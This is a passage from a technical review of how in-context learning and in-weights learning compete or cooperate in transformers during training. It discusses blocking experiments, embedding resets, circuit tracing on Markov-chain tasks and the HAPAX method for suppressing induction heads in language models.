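These experiments provide stronger evidence for cooperation than for competition for components, which is the reverse of what the older literature would suggest. Transplanting a frozen layer from a CIWL network is a direct intervention, and it can clearly speed up the formation of ICL. The claim that the strategies compete for the first layer rests on attention patterns, swaps that show a change of function, and continued runs that competition through the loss would explain equally well.

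The transplants test only how CIWL affects ICL. If both strategies help train the second layer, ICL should speed up CIWL too. A network that cannot develop ICL should then take longer to reach CIWL, unless the lack of competition makes up for the lost help. When Singh and colleagues blocked ICL throughout training, CIWL emerged at about its usual pace.

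## Blocking one strategy throughout training

If two strategies hold each other back, blocking one throughout training should make the other develop sooner or more strongly. This holds whether they compete for heads or through the loss (as in the earlier table of predictions). The other strategy should keep its usual schedule only if the two don't compete and simply develop at different speeds.

Researchers have blocked each of the two strategies, though not to measure competition between them. In an appendix to their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues blocked in-context learning (ICL) to rule out other explanations of why it appears at all. Anand, Lepori and colleagues blocked in-weights learning in a different task to make ICL last.

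### Training without previous-token attention

Singh and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that a network trained on bursty data has to pass through ICL to reach CIWL. They prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token throughout training and left everything else free to learn. Because a label could not pick up information about the picture beside it, ICL never appeared. CIWL still formed on nearly the usual schedule, so the network does not need to learn ICL first.

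ICL was still possible in principle with the block in place. Because this network learns its own position encodings, a first-layer head could have attended from the query to the matching picture and copied that picture's position. A second-layer head could then have attended to the label, one position later, but the network did not learn this route.

In the one-layer network mentioned earlier, the architecture itself prevents ICL. Singh and colleagues trained this network on the same bursty data, and it learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did. Its heads found and copied the label in the same way as the two-layer network's second-layer heads.

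This control confirms that CIWL can form without ICL, but it provides little evidence about timing. The one-layer network has half as many heads, and its circuit has fewer parts to bring together, so it could learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to ICL. The CIWL-only run used for the transplants has a similar problem because it was trained on different data. Only the run with blocked attention had the same depth and data as the standard run.

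### What the unchanged schedule implies

The block may free first-layer heads for CIWL and also push some of them into the state that CIWL uses. The first label is at position 2, where a head can attend only to that label and the picture before it. If the block acts before the softmax, all the attention at this position goes to the label itself, as most of it does in the standard run once CIWL has taken over. If ICL's use of these heads were delaying CIWL, CIWL should have appeared sooner in this run.

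The CIWL score was also probably biased slightly towards the blocked network. The CIWL test contains no matching picture, so active ICL circuits can only add noise to the answer. Without them, the score could rise sooner even if the CIWL circuit developed no faster.

The result therefore gives little evidence that ICL delays CIWL, which counts against any account in which the two strategies strongly suppress each other. It fits better with an account in which CIWL suppresses ICL but not the reverse. In the continued runs, an established CIWL circuit kept ICL from forming, while the absence of ICL had little effect on how early CIWL formed. CIWL would then develop largely independently of ICL and eventually displace it.

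However, as the shared-vector model suggested, the relief from competition and the loss of ICL's help in building the second layer could cancel out. To see how large these effects could be, suppose that each vector in the model is a single number with a target of 1. The part that only CIWL uses then grows at the rate

dd/dt = 2(E₁ + μ₁)(1 − bcd)bc − 2αa²d

With μ₁ and α at 0.1, as in the original simulation, and d at 0.1, the rates are:

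| Situation | a | b and c | Growth rate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL has formed | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| ICL blocked, second layer complete | 0 | 1 | 1.98 |
| ICL blocked, second layer still weak | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

Blocking ICL makes d grow about twelve times as fast if the second layer is already complete. If the second layer is still weak because ICL did not help to build it, nearly all of that gain disappears. This illustration uses convenient numbers, and the two effects would probably not balance so closely in the transformer.

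An experiment could check for this by giving two networks the same frozen second half from the standard run and blocking previous-token attention in only one. ICL could no longer help CIWL by building that half, so if CIWL rose faster in the blocked network, that would be better evidence of competition.

The optimiser may also mask competition through the loss. Singh and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the whole gradient for a weight becomes ten times weaker, its updates soon return to roughly their former size. The same change would make learning ten times slower in the two mathematical models, which use plain gradient descent. ICL could therefore remove most of the error that trains CIWL and still delay CIWL only a little.

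The comparison also has practical limits. It rests on plotted curves, and Singh and colleagues say the block had relatively little effect without giving a figure for how far the CIWL schedule moved. They show only one blocked run, and the timing of the standard run varies with the initial weights, so a modest speed-up could easily go unnoticed.

The clamp also restricts the first layer in ways unrelated to ICL. Neither the second picture nor the query can attend to the label before it. If CIWL uses those connections, losing them could slow it and mask a benefit from the absence of ICL.

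A more sensitive test would use the brief dip in CIWL performance in the standard run while ICL forms. If ICL causes the dip, blocking ICL should remove it. Singh and colleagues do not report whether the dip disappeared.

### Removing three heads before and after learning

The other explanation Singh and colleagues tested was inspired by the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks well suited to a task. ICL might appear early only because the starting weights happen to be close to an induction circuit.

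Removing first-layer Heads 1, 4 and 7 abolished ICL in checkpoints near its peak. The experimenters then retrained the network from the same initial weights with these three heads switched off from the first update. ICL still emerged, slightly later than usual, and faded a little more slowly.

The two removals had such different effects because only one was followed by training. In a checkpoint, the second layer depends on picture information that Heads 1, 4 and 7 add to the labels. Removing those heads removes that information, and without further training, no other head can learn to supply it. When the heads are missing from the start, matching and copying would still reduce the error, so training can build the circuit from the five remaining heads.

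Removing a component from a trained network therefore shows only whether the network uses it. Testing whether training needs the component requires removing it before training starts. A component can also matter more during training than afterward. In the 2024 clamping study, having multiple second-layer heads made the network learn faster, although the finished network hardly needed most of them.

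An ablation of a checkpoint can show that ICL uses three particular heads, but not that it has to use them. If CIWL took over those heads, ICL could in principle move to others. The two strategies would then compete for the layer as a whole, and only if it had too few heads for both.

ICL faded more slowly in the run with five heads. If it fades because the first layer is too crowded, it should have faded sooner with fewer heads in that layer. This is weak evidence against a shortage, because CIWL could also have used the missing heads, and any delay to CIWL would let ICL last longer whether or not the strategies compete for space.

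The experiment shows that ICL does not depend on a lottery ticket, meaning favourable starting weights, in these three heads. The other five heads might also have started with favourable weights, but luck is an unlikely explanation because ICL rose and fell in a similar way with other random seeds. The starting weights may affect where ICL forms more than whether it forms, as in the three-layer model of *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*.

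### Resetting what the embeddings have stored

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) blocked the opposite strategy by repeatedly erasing a network's word embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each word at the input. Their main task uses an artificial language of nouns and adjectives. The network sees a short sentence such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by either its noun or its adjective as a query. The correct response is "happy dog dog" if the query is "dog" and "happy happy happy" if the query is "happy".

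To answer, the network has to determine whether the query is a noun or an adjective. It can memorise this for each of 10,000 words, or work it out from the word's place in the sentence. One word in ten can be either, so a network that only memorises can reach at most 95% accuracy. These ambiguous words give ICL a small advantage, and ICL did not emerge at all without them.

Anand and colleagues distinguish two forms of ICL. Conditional ICL uses the context but may still depend on what the embeddings encode about the words. Structural ICL works even when a word's embedding is replaced with a random vector, so the model can infer the word's role only from the structure of the sentence. In ordinary training, structural ICL appeared early and then vanished, while conditional ICL usually survived in some form. But when the data was very skewed, the model memorised common words and both forms of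 ICL eventually disappeared.

The experimenters blocked the strategy with a method called active forgetting, giving every word a new random embedding at regular intervals without resetting the rest of the six-layer transformer. They tried intervals of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps and chose 1,000. The network used the same matrix to read and produce words, so each reset erased both its input and output embeddings. In a variant called temporary forgetting, the resets stopped after an initial period and the embeddings then trained normally.

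On very skewed data, the three kinds of training gave these results:

| Training | Resets | Words with random embeddings | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Early success, then failure | Mostly from memory | Poor accuracy |
| Active forgetting | Throughout | Nearly perfect | From context | From context |
| Temporary forgetting | Initial period only | Nearly perfect | Mostly from memory | From context |

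Active forgetting blocked the intended strategy. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could tell nouns from adjectives almost perfectly by their embeddings, and its accuracy first rose above chance when structural ICL disappeared. With active forgetting, its accuracy never rose above chance. But the network's performance dropped after each reset, and on very skewed data it needed almost 60,000 steps before it relied mainly on context for common words.

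Temporary forgetting is more informative about competition, because memorisation becomes possible again once the resets stop. Anand and colleagues found that structural ICL could then persist while the network memorised common words, although a short initial period of resets was not always enough. They found similar results with a four-layer transformer on a version of the picture-label task that replaced the pictures with 1,600 learned tokens. Resets every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps preserved structural ICL, and the network still used its weights for common tokens about 90% as much as it otherwise would.

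So the two strategies can coexist in one network, at least when they handle different words. But ICL remained useful for the rare and ambiguous words, more than it does for the fixed labels of the Omniglot task. The noun-adjective network could also store its associations in the embeddings and use the attention heads for ICL, so the experiment does not show that both strategies could share a set of heads.

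Blocking in-weights learning does not always help ICL. The ICL-only data in the Omniglot experiments also left nothing to memorise, yet the network struggled to develop ICL. The resets preserved an ability that the noun-adjective network acquired easily in ordinary training, so they are better evidence of why ICL fades than of what it needs to form.

### Freed components, restored error or familiar inputs

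A reset could preserve ICL by freeing parts of the network that memorisation would have used. It also removes memorised answers, which raises the loss again and gives training more error to reduce through ICL. Active forgetting does both at once, so its success doesn't show whether ICL and memorisation compete for components or through the loss.

A network might fail the test for structural ICL without any competition between strategies. Anand and colleagues point out that resets make random embeddings a normal part of training. In an ordinary run, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives move into separate clusters, far from the random vectors used in the test. The network might fail because those vectors have become unfamiliar, even if the circuit that reads the sentence structure is intact. The survival of conditional ICL in most ordinary runs fits this explanation.

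Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *To See the Unseen*, one that involves no rival strategy. They trained transformers on logic problems with arbitrary variable names, such as "If A then B", and kept 100 names out of the training data. The vectors the network uses to produce these unseen names became nearly identical, so it could hardly tell the names apart.

They prove that this happens under gradient descent with weight decay once the network fits its data well. If D is the distance between the vectors of two unseen names, each update gives

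D(new) ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × D(old)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay strength, r the largest possible length of the network's final vectors, and p the highest probability it gives to either name on any training example. As the network learns that these names are never the answer, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks at every step. If λη is 0.0001, the distance falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps. In practice, Lazić and colleagues also saw the vectors converge with the AdamW optimiser, even without weight decay.

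Resetting the embeddings restores the differences between them, which Lazić and colleagues argue is why active forgetting works. Freezing the embeddings also kept them from becoming alike. Either method, combined with varied training names and an added copying mechanism, allowed the network to reason with unseen names. Freezing causes no periodic jumps in error, so such jumps cannot be essential in this task.

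However, the collapse explains less about the original experiment. Anand and colleagues tested structural ICL with newly drawn random vectors, which could not have converged because they had not been through training. Unfamiliar inputs better explain the failure on that test.

In a further experiment, Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model, on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps. At each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and restored the original embeddings after the update, so the model never lost the information stored in them.

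They tested it on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where the model had to prefer Z to Y. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary tokens fell only slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The original 2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was not ignoring the context. Plain induction, which finds the earlier X and copies what followed it, would favour the wrong answer, Y.

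This improvement did not require erasing the embeddings, which counts against the idea that structural ICL can return only when the space they occupy becomes free. The result does not show whether the model improved because the random vectors restored an error or because it became more familiar with them. Each random vector creates an error that stored knowledge of the word cannot remove, but it also gives the model practice with the kind of input used in the test.

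The results with the artificial language provide some evidence for the familiarity explanation. After active or temporary forgetting, the networks handled new random embeddings well if they came from the distribution used for the resets. They succeeded only partly or not at all with random vectors from other distributions. Anand and colleagues note that no network can work without some assumptions about the geometry of its inputs, so this result does not prove that the networks lacked a general strategy. But if the resets had helped only by restoring the error that trains ICL, it is not obvious why the benefit would depend so strongly on the kind of random vector.

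## Circuit tracing in Markov-chain tasks, where speed and capacity set different limits

In the labelling tasks, the weights store pairs, such as a character and its label. Other researchers train transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. A network that memorises these chains has to store whole tables of probabilities, and it uses its MLPs to do so. Two limits seem to govern this kind of memorisation: how quickly it forms compared with the rival strategy, and how much the network can store.

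### Counting transitions or recognising the chain

Park, Lubana and colleagues introduced the task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). Before training, they draw K random transition matrices, each containing the probabilities of moving between ten states. For each training sequence, they pick one matrix and run its chain for 512 steps. The network has to predict every next state, and the input has no label identifying the chain.

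One solution is to count how often each state has followed the current one. Suppose the sequence so far is 3 7 3 2 3 7 3. State 7 has followed 3 twice, and state 2 has followed it once. A network that adds one to every count, to allow for transitions it has not yet seen, gives 7 a probability of 3/13, 2 a probability of 2/13, and every other state 1/13. This works for any chain, including new ones. A cruder version counts only how often each state occurs. It would make 3 the most likely next state because 3 has occurred most often, even though 3 has never followed itself.

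The network can also store the K matrices in its weights and infer which chain produced the sequence. Ideally, it would calculate how probable the observed transitions are under each stored chain and give the most weight to the chains that fit best. A cruder version compares only how often each state appears. Recognition needs much less context than counting. Gibson and colleagues calculate that with 128 chains, ideal recognition from transitions is close to its best after about 100 states, while counting transitions does comparably well only after about 10,000. But recognition fails on chains that the network has not stored.

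Counting is ICL in the usual sense. Recognition combines ICL with in-weights learning, since the network uses the context to select a transition matrix stored in its weights. Recognition differs from CIWL because the network does not copy its answer from the context, so the predicted state need not have appeared in the sequence.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the four strategies apart. They shuffled the input, which harms only strategies that use transitions, and they checked whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training matrices than to a fresh random set. Their two-layer transformer recognised the chains when trained on few of them and counted when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of chains, it learned to count transitions and then slowly returned to recognition. At 64 chains, the return began after about 1,000 training steps.

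They describe this as a competition between algorithms, and support this by fitting the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies. The fit is almost perfect, and weights fitted on the training chains also predict how well the network does on new ones. However, the weights must sum to one, so one strategy's share can rise only if another's falls. The fit shows which strategy controls the output, but it would look the same whether or not the strategies shared any parts.

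When Park and colleagues made the embedding four times wider, the network needed 1,024 chains, sixteen times as many, before it counted transitions. They infer that the wider network memorised faster. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, however, wider networks kept ICL for longer, so extra width doesn't always favour the same strategy.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases and traced the circuit behind each. Their transformer processes sequences of 256 states and has a 64-dimensional residual stream and two layers, each with one attention head followed by an MLP. It has 23 edges, or connections through which one part can pass information to a later one, counting queries, keys and values separately.

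To test an edge, they ran the network on 512 sequences and stored the vector that each edge transmitted. They then ran the same sequences again, replacing the vectors on one edge with their average over the batch. The average keeps what the sequences have in common but removes what distinguishes them. The more the predictions changed, the more important they considered the edge. They kept the edges whose importance was above a threshold, cut all the others at once, and checked whether adding or removing single edges made a difference.

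Of the four first-draft circuits, the one for counting states needed no correction, and the other three needed one or two edges added or removed. Networks restricted to the final circuits kept much of their performance. Removing any further edge made the predictions worse, and restoring one improved them only slightly.

| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
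| Counting states | Averages over the sequence | Not used | The first turns the average into a prediction |
| Recognising the chain from states | Averages over the sequence | Minor role | Both combine the average with the current state to retrieve a prediction |
| Counting transitions | Attends to the previous state | Attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The first prepares the pairs, the second produces the prediction |
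| Recognising the chain from transitions | Attends to the previous state | Averages over the sequence | The first encodes each pair, the second retrieves a prediction |

The circuit for counting transitions is an induction circuit that averages over all the matches. The circuit for recognising a chain from transitions is less familiar. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

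φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. The second MLP combines φ with the current state to produce a prediction. λ has to encode pairs of states nonlinearly. If it added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB, and averaging would erase the information about transitions.

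To test this reading, they took the task vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to B's transition matrix.

The tracing is least complete for the networks most relevant to transience. The memorising circuits come from a network trained on 32 chains, which never goes through a phase of counting transitions. Networks trained on 64 or 128 chains performed poorly when restricted to the traced recognition circuit, and they needed many more edges to recover their performance. At 128 chains, a network first counts transitions and only later recognises chains, so the circuit that replaces counting is more complex than the one in the table. Swapping task vectors still worked in these networks, which suggests that the general design is the same.

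### Which layer the strategies share

Both strategies that use transitions need the first attention layer to attend to the previous state, and both use the first MLP to process the resulting pairs. They differ in the second attention layer, which searches for matches in the counting strategy but averages over all positions in the recognition strategy. A network that moves from counting to recognition can therefore keep its first attention layer mostly unchanged but has to change its second.

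The Omniglot network did the opposite, keeping its second layer and changing its first. This seems to be because the two strategies share a different step in each task. In Omniglot, both strategies end by finding a label and copying it, but they differ in where the picture information attached to the label comes from. With Markov chains, both begin by collecting pairs of neighbouring states, but they use those pairs differently. The shared layer is the one that carries out the common step, so we can't use a result from one task to predict which layer will be shared in another.

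The evidence that the strategies share components is weaker for Markov chains. Gibson and colleagues measured attention patterns in trained networks and cut edges in them. Their results show that both strategies need the same operation, but the strategies could use different weights for it, since the clamping study found that heads with the same attention pattern can write in different directions. Combining the first layer from a run's counting phase with the later parts from its recognition phase would test whether the strategies share weights, as the checkpoint swaps did for Omniglot.

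Another experiment suggests that the strategies need not conflict in the second attention layer, although competition seems likely there because the layer's single head can't concentrate on a few matching positions and spread its attention evenly at the same time. Gibson and colleagues restricted the layer to even attention, which makes an induction circuit impossible. With a residual stream of about 100 dimensions, the usual four phases still appeared.

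This restricted network can generalise because its averaging circuit can also count transitions. Ten states have 100 possible transitions, so a task vector with about 100 dimensions can hold the frequency of each one. With enough training chains, the second MLP learns to use these frequencies instead of looking up a stored chain. Counting and recognition then use the same attention patterns in both layers. If counting also fades in such a network, the cause can't be a conflict over where the heads attend, though the strategies could still compete inside the MLPs.

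### The first threshold depends on speed

Below a threshold number of chains, K₁*, the network goes from counting states to recognising chains and never counts transitions. Above K₁*, it starts counting transitions before it recognises chains. Gibson and colleagues put the threshold at about 94 chains, using induction attention in the second layer to decide whether a network had crossed it.

They attribute the threshold to what they call a kinetic competition. Memorisation takes longer as the number of chains, K, increases, whereas the time needed to form the induction circuit hardly depends on K. The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal.

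To explain the timing of the induction circuit, they built a reduced attention-only transformer with eight parameters besides its position biases. Two of these quantities, δ for previous-state attention and β for matching, dominate its learning. While both are close to zero, they grow at roughly constant rates:

dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

N is the sequence length, and H, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, grows like the logarithm of N. I and F are positive constants that depend on the kind of chains, with F about 0.08 here. K does not appear. Once β and δ are large enough, the loss drops suddenly. The theory predicts that this takes time proportional to N/log N, and a simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent matched the prediction. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory leaves out.

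The constant F comes from a correlation in the sequences. On average, these chains are slightly more likely than chance to return after two steps to the state they came from, so the previous state weakly predicts the next one. A direct path from the first layer to the output can use this correlation, which makes previous-state attention start to grow. As the theory predicts, δ grew with the square of time instead of linearly when Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation from the sequences. The direct path therefore helps build part of the induction circuit, even though the finished circuit doesn't need it, much as CIWL may help ICL in the Omniglot network.

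Two interventions on training support the kinetic explanation of K₁*. Weakening the gradient for previous-state attention in the first layer, without changing how the network computes its predictions, slowed the induction circuit and roughly doubled K₁*. Feeding the identity of the chain directly into the second MLP made memorising faster and raised K₁* about tenfold.

Weakening the gradient is a cleaner test than supplying the identity of the chain. It is a milder form of freezing that slows the component's learning without changing which solutions the network can represent. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorisation, but it also means the network no longer has to infer the chain from the context, so part of the tenfold rise may come from making recognition a better strategy.

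At this threshold, the strategy that develops faster wins, but speed alone doesn't explain why the other fails to appear later. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the seed. Each network either developed the induction circuit early or had not developed it after 50,000 updates. If the strategies developed independently, the slower networks should have acquired the circuit late. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same split in their labelling task.

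To explain the split, Gibson and colleagues suppose that the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of two strategies. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the gradients that train them are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The weights also shift towards whichever strategy currently predicts better, so the strategies compete through the loss and a small early lead grows.

The argument assumes that the two strategies have separate parameters, but the traced circuits contradict this. At K₁*, the competing strategies are counting transitions, which needs the first layer's only head to attend to the previous state, and recognising the chain from states, which needs that head to average over the sequence. Competition for the head would also produce a sharp split between networks, and slowing one strategy would shift the threshold in the same direction. The two interventions therefore confirm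 that the strategies' relative learning speeds matter, but they don't show how one strategy suppresses the other. Giving the first layer a second head would help distinguish the explanations.

### The second threshold depends on capacity

Between K₁* and a second threshold, K₂*, the network first counts transitions, then switches to recognising chains because recognition leaves less error. Counts from a sequence of only 256 states are noisy, while a network that has identified the chain can use its exact probabilities. Gibson and colleagues therefore interpret the fading of counting as a form of overfitting. Variation between pictures puts ICL at a similar disadvantage in Omniglot.

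The second threshold is harder to observe, because a network that is still counting at the end of a run might have switched if training had continued. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from the length of the transient phase. They measured the time from the appearance of transition counting until the training loss fell below the lowest value that counting can achieve, which is impossible without some memorisation. This time, Δτ, followed a power law:

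Δτ ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and K₂* ≈ 7,000

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the transient phase lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, because the distance to the threshold K₂* halves from 6,000 to 3,000. With 6,000 chains, it lasts 36 times as long as with 1,000. The predicted time becomes infinite at K₂*.

They also estimated what fraction of its chains each network would eventually memorise. Beyond about 256 chains this fraction fell steadily, and extending the trend suggests that the network would memorise none at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and the power law is based on the medians of four seeds, so they are better evidence that there is a threshold in the thousands than of its exact value. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, adding classes slowed the decline of ICL but did not prevent it, as one would expect below such a threshold.

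A simplified model of the recognition circuit provides evidence that storage sets the limit. Its first MLP receives the pairs of states directly. The model averages the results into a task vector and passes this to a second MLP with the current state. It cannot form an induction circuit. For each version of the model, the experimenters searched for the largest number of chains at which memorising still gave a lower loss than counting transitions would.

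When the task vector had fewer than 100 dimensions, that number grew roughly exponentially with the vector's size. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP made the number about ten times smaller, while adding one to the first MLP hardly changed it. The bottleneck is therefore mainly in turning a task vector into the right probabilities, and less in recognising which chain produced the sequence.

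The stripped-down model contains no rival circuit, so its limit can't result from competition. If the same limit applies in the full transformer, counting survives above K₂* because recognition can't outperform it, not because counting still occupies a shared head. Extending the limit to the full transformer is an inference, but a reasonable one given how similar the two circuits are. The three explanations of transience concern what happens while both strategies are viable, so they are separate from capacity, which determines whether a later strategy can outperform ICL at all.

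The two thresholds also explain an apparent disagreement over whether speed or storage determines if a network memorises or generalises. Nguyen and Reddy found that speed explained the transition in their network, and that transition corresponds to K₁*. A network trained for long enough on enough chains would reach K₂* instead.

### Three directions for ICL and one for IWL

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* derives in advance which weight changes training can produce, whereas circuit tracing works out which connections a trained network uses. Its main theorem is that, under idealised assumptions about the data and embeddings, a network whose weights start as combinations of certain simple operations, such as attending to the previous position, keeps weights of that form throughout training. For a network with two attention-only layers and one head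 per layer, these combinations form a 28-dimensional set.

The theorem does not show that a network starting elsewhere will move into the set, but in the experiments the weights did become more aligned with it. On a task of completing pairs of tokens, learning concentrated on four directions:

| Direction | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| α | First attention layer | Attends to the previous token |
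| β | Second attention layer | Matches the query to that token |
| γ | Output matrix | Reads out what the second layer retrieved |
| δ | Output matrix | Maps the query straight to its memorised partner |

The first three make up an induction circuit. The fourth is pure IWL, because it needs neither attention head and does not use the context. It formed first and had almost reached its final strength before the other three had changed much, the reverse of the order in the Omniglot runs.

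The paper uses "competition" in two senses. The rival induction circuits of the three-layer network compete for layers. ICL and IWL compete through the loss, meaning that δ weakens the gradient for α, β and γ.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* reports ablations confirming that α, β and γ alone produce ICL and that δ alone produces IWL. In a separate run, the experimenters projected the weights back onto these four directions after every update, which removed all other changes. The learning curves hardly differed from those of an unrestricted network, so the four directions are enough to reproduce the usual course of training. But both strategies could still develop in that run, so it doesn't measure how much either delays the other.

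The data can also strengthen ICL directly. According to another theorem, the gradient for the induction circuit is about b times as large when the relevant pair appears b times, rather than once, among a much larger number of irrelevant pairs. In the earlier worked example, established IWL left the induction circuit with 19% of its gradient. If both results hold together, five appearances of the relevant pair would roughly make up for that loss.

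The strategies have little opportunity to compete for components in this design. IWL doesn't use the attention heads, and the theory assumes that each head writes to a separate part of the residual stream, so γ and δ can share the output matrix without interfering. The result shows that strategies can hinder each other through the loss alone, but it doesn't show that they do so when both need the same head, as ICL and CIWL may in Omniglot.

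The theorem and the order in which the directions grew are only indirect evidence for the size of the delay in this network. Training with δ held at zero throughout would measure it directly.

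## Suppressing induction heads in language models

Researchers can clamp one circuit at zero throughout training when the network has two layers and the data are artificial. They rarely do this in language models, partly because nobody knows what state each of the hundreds of heads should be in when processing ordinary text. In the picture-label task, by contrast, the experimenter knows which label a head should attend to in every sequence. Another reason is that clamping would add to the computation needed for training, which was about 576 GPU hours for each 1-billion-parameter language model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025).

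Researchers therefore change the loss or the training data to make copying less or more useful, then remove heads from the trained model to see which ones it depends on. These methods are less precise than a clamp. Most of the studies also examine competition between copying and another way of using the context, whereas in Omniglot, ICL competed with recall from the weights.

### Penalising and resetting heads

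*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for suppressing a strategy during training. It studied a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. Some of the model's heads normally come to attend along grammatical relations. When the researchers penalized this attention during training, another strategy developed. Şahin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the model needs syntactic attention to acquire grammatical abilities later, so the replacement was not a full substitute. Neither strategy was ICL or in-weights recall in the sense used here. The study shows that suppressing one strategy can bring out another, as competition would also predict, but it does not show whether the two need the same heads.

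Şahin and colleagues first tried a similar penalty on induction heads. It penalised each head's prefix-matching score, which is the attention the head gives to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When they applied the penalty on separate random sequences, the model still copied in natural text. When they applied it on the training text, the score fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences. Its heads now attended to a position next to the usual one and read the information there.

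They also randomly reinitialised a head's weights during training whenever its score rose above 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser state for those heads, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose.

The small Omniglot network also rebuilt ICL after losing three first-layer heads at the start of training. Blocking particular heads seems to move the circuit elsewhere rather than eliminate it, as long as copying lowers the error.

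### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues therefore changed which tokens count towards the training loss. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. In the sequence A B C A B D, the second B doesn't count, because the pair A B has occurred before. The second A does count, because there is no earlier C that an induction head could use to predict it.

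An ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads, started from the same weights and trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX masked the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. A stricter variant also treated similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and masked 52.5%.

In the ordinary model, 12 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control model trained with the same number of tokens masked at random reached 93.5%, so the drop in accuracy came from which tokens were masked rather than how many. Şahin and colleagues report that by the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy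 was 66% below the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model was still near 94%, the HAPAX model had regained some ability to copy.

HAPAX can also reward the model for avoiding repetition, in addition to removing the reward for it. Suppose A B has occurred and A appears again. The loss ignores the next token if it is B, so only other continuations count, and the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid B. Two results fit this explanation. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random.

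### Does suppressing copying free anything for other abilities?

The main test used what Şahin and colleagues call abstractive tasks, in which the model has to generate the answer itself. For example, it should continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The context shows the task, and the weights supply the fact. Both strategies therefore use the context, so the experiment does not test ICL against pure recall.

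When a task has few possible answers, the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can answer correctly by copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test that kept the correct answer out of the examples.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks, usual examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
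| All 34 abstractive tasks, correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Four word-form and word-meaning tasks, usual examples | 30.3% | 39.8% | 18.3% |
| Eight translation tasks, usual examples | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |

Abstractive ICL clearly survived without most of the copying. A pair of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results. But the second row of the table probably overstates how well HAPAX does, because a habit of avoiding earlier answers helps when the correct answer is never among the examples. On sentiment classification, the HAPAX model scored 17.4% with the usual examples and 36.8% with the correct answer excluded, while the ordinary model dropped from 64.6% to 2.7%.

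The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because nearly every word in these tasks has its own answer and excluding it changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model did better here too, for instance scoring 76.6% on forming plurals against the ordinary model's 63.9%. This could mean that abstractive ICL benefits when copying is weaker. But it could also mean only that the ordinary model sometimes copies a wrong answer from the examples, in which case the conflict would be over the output rather than over heads.

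Timing is a more direct test of competition. If copying occupied heads that abstractive ICL needed, suppressing it should have let abstractive ICL form sooner. With the correct answer excluded, both models improved at about the same time. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, all the models stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose together. This resembles the blocking run in the small transformer, where CIWL followed nearly its usual schedule without ICL.

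Competition through the loss is less likely here than in Omniglot, where ICL and CIWL answer the same queries. In natural text, copying mostly improves predictions of repeated tokens, while abstractive ICL helps predict others. The unchanged timing is therefore evidence mainly against competition for heads, and only against competition strong enough to be detectable despite some remaining copying.

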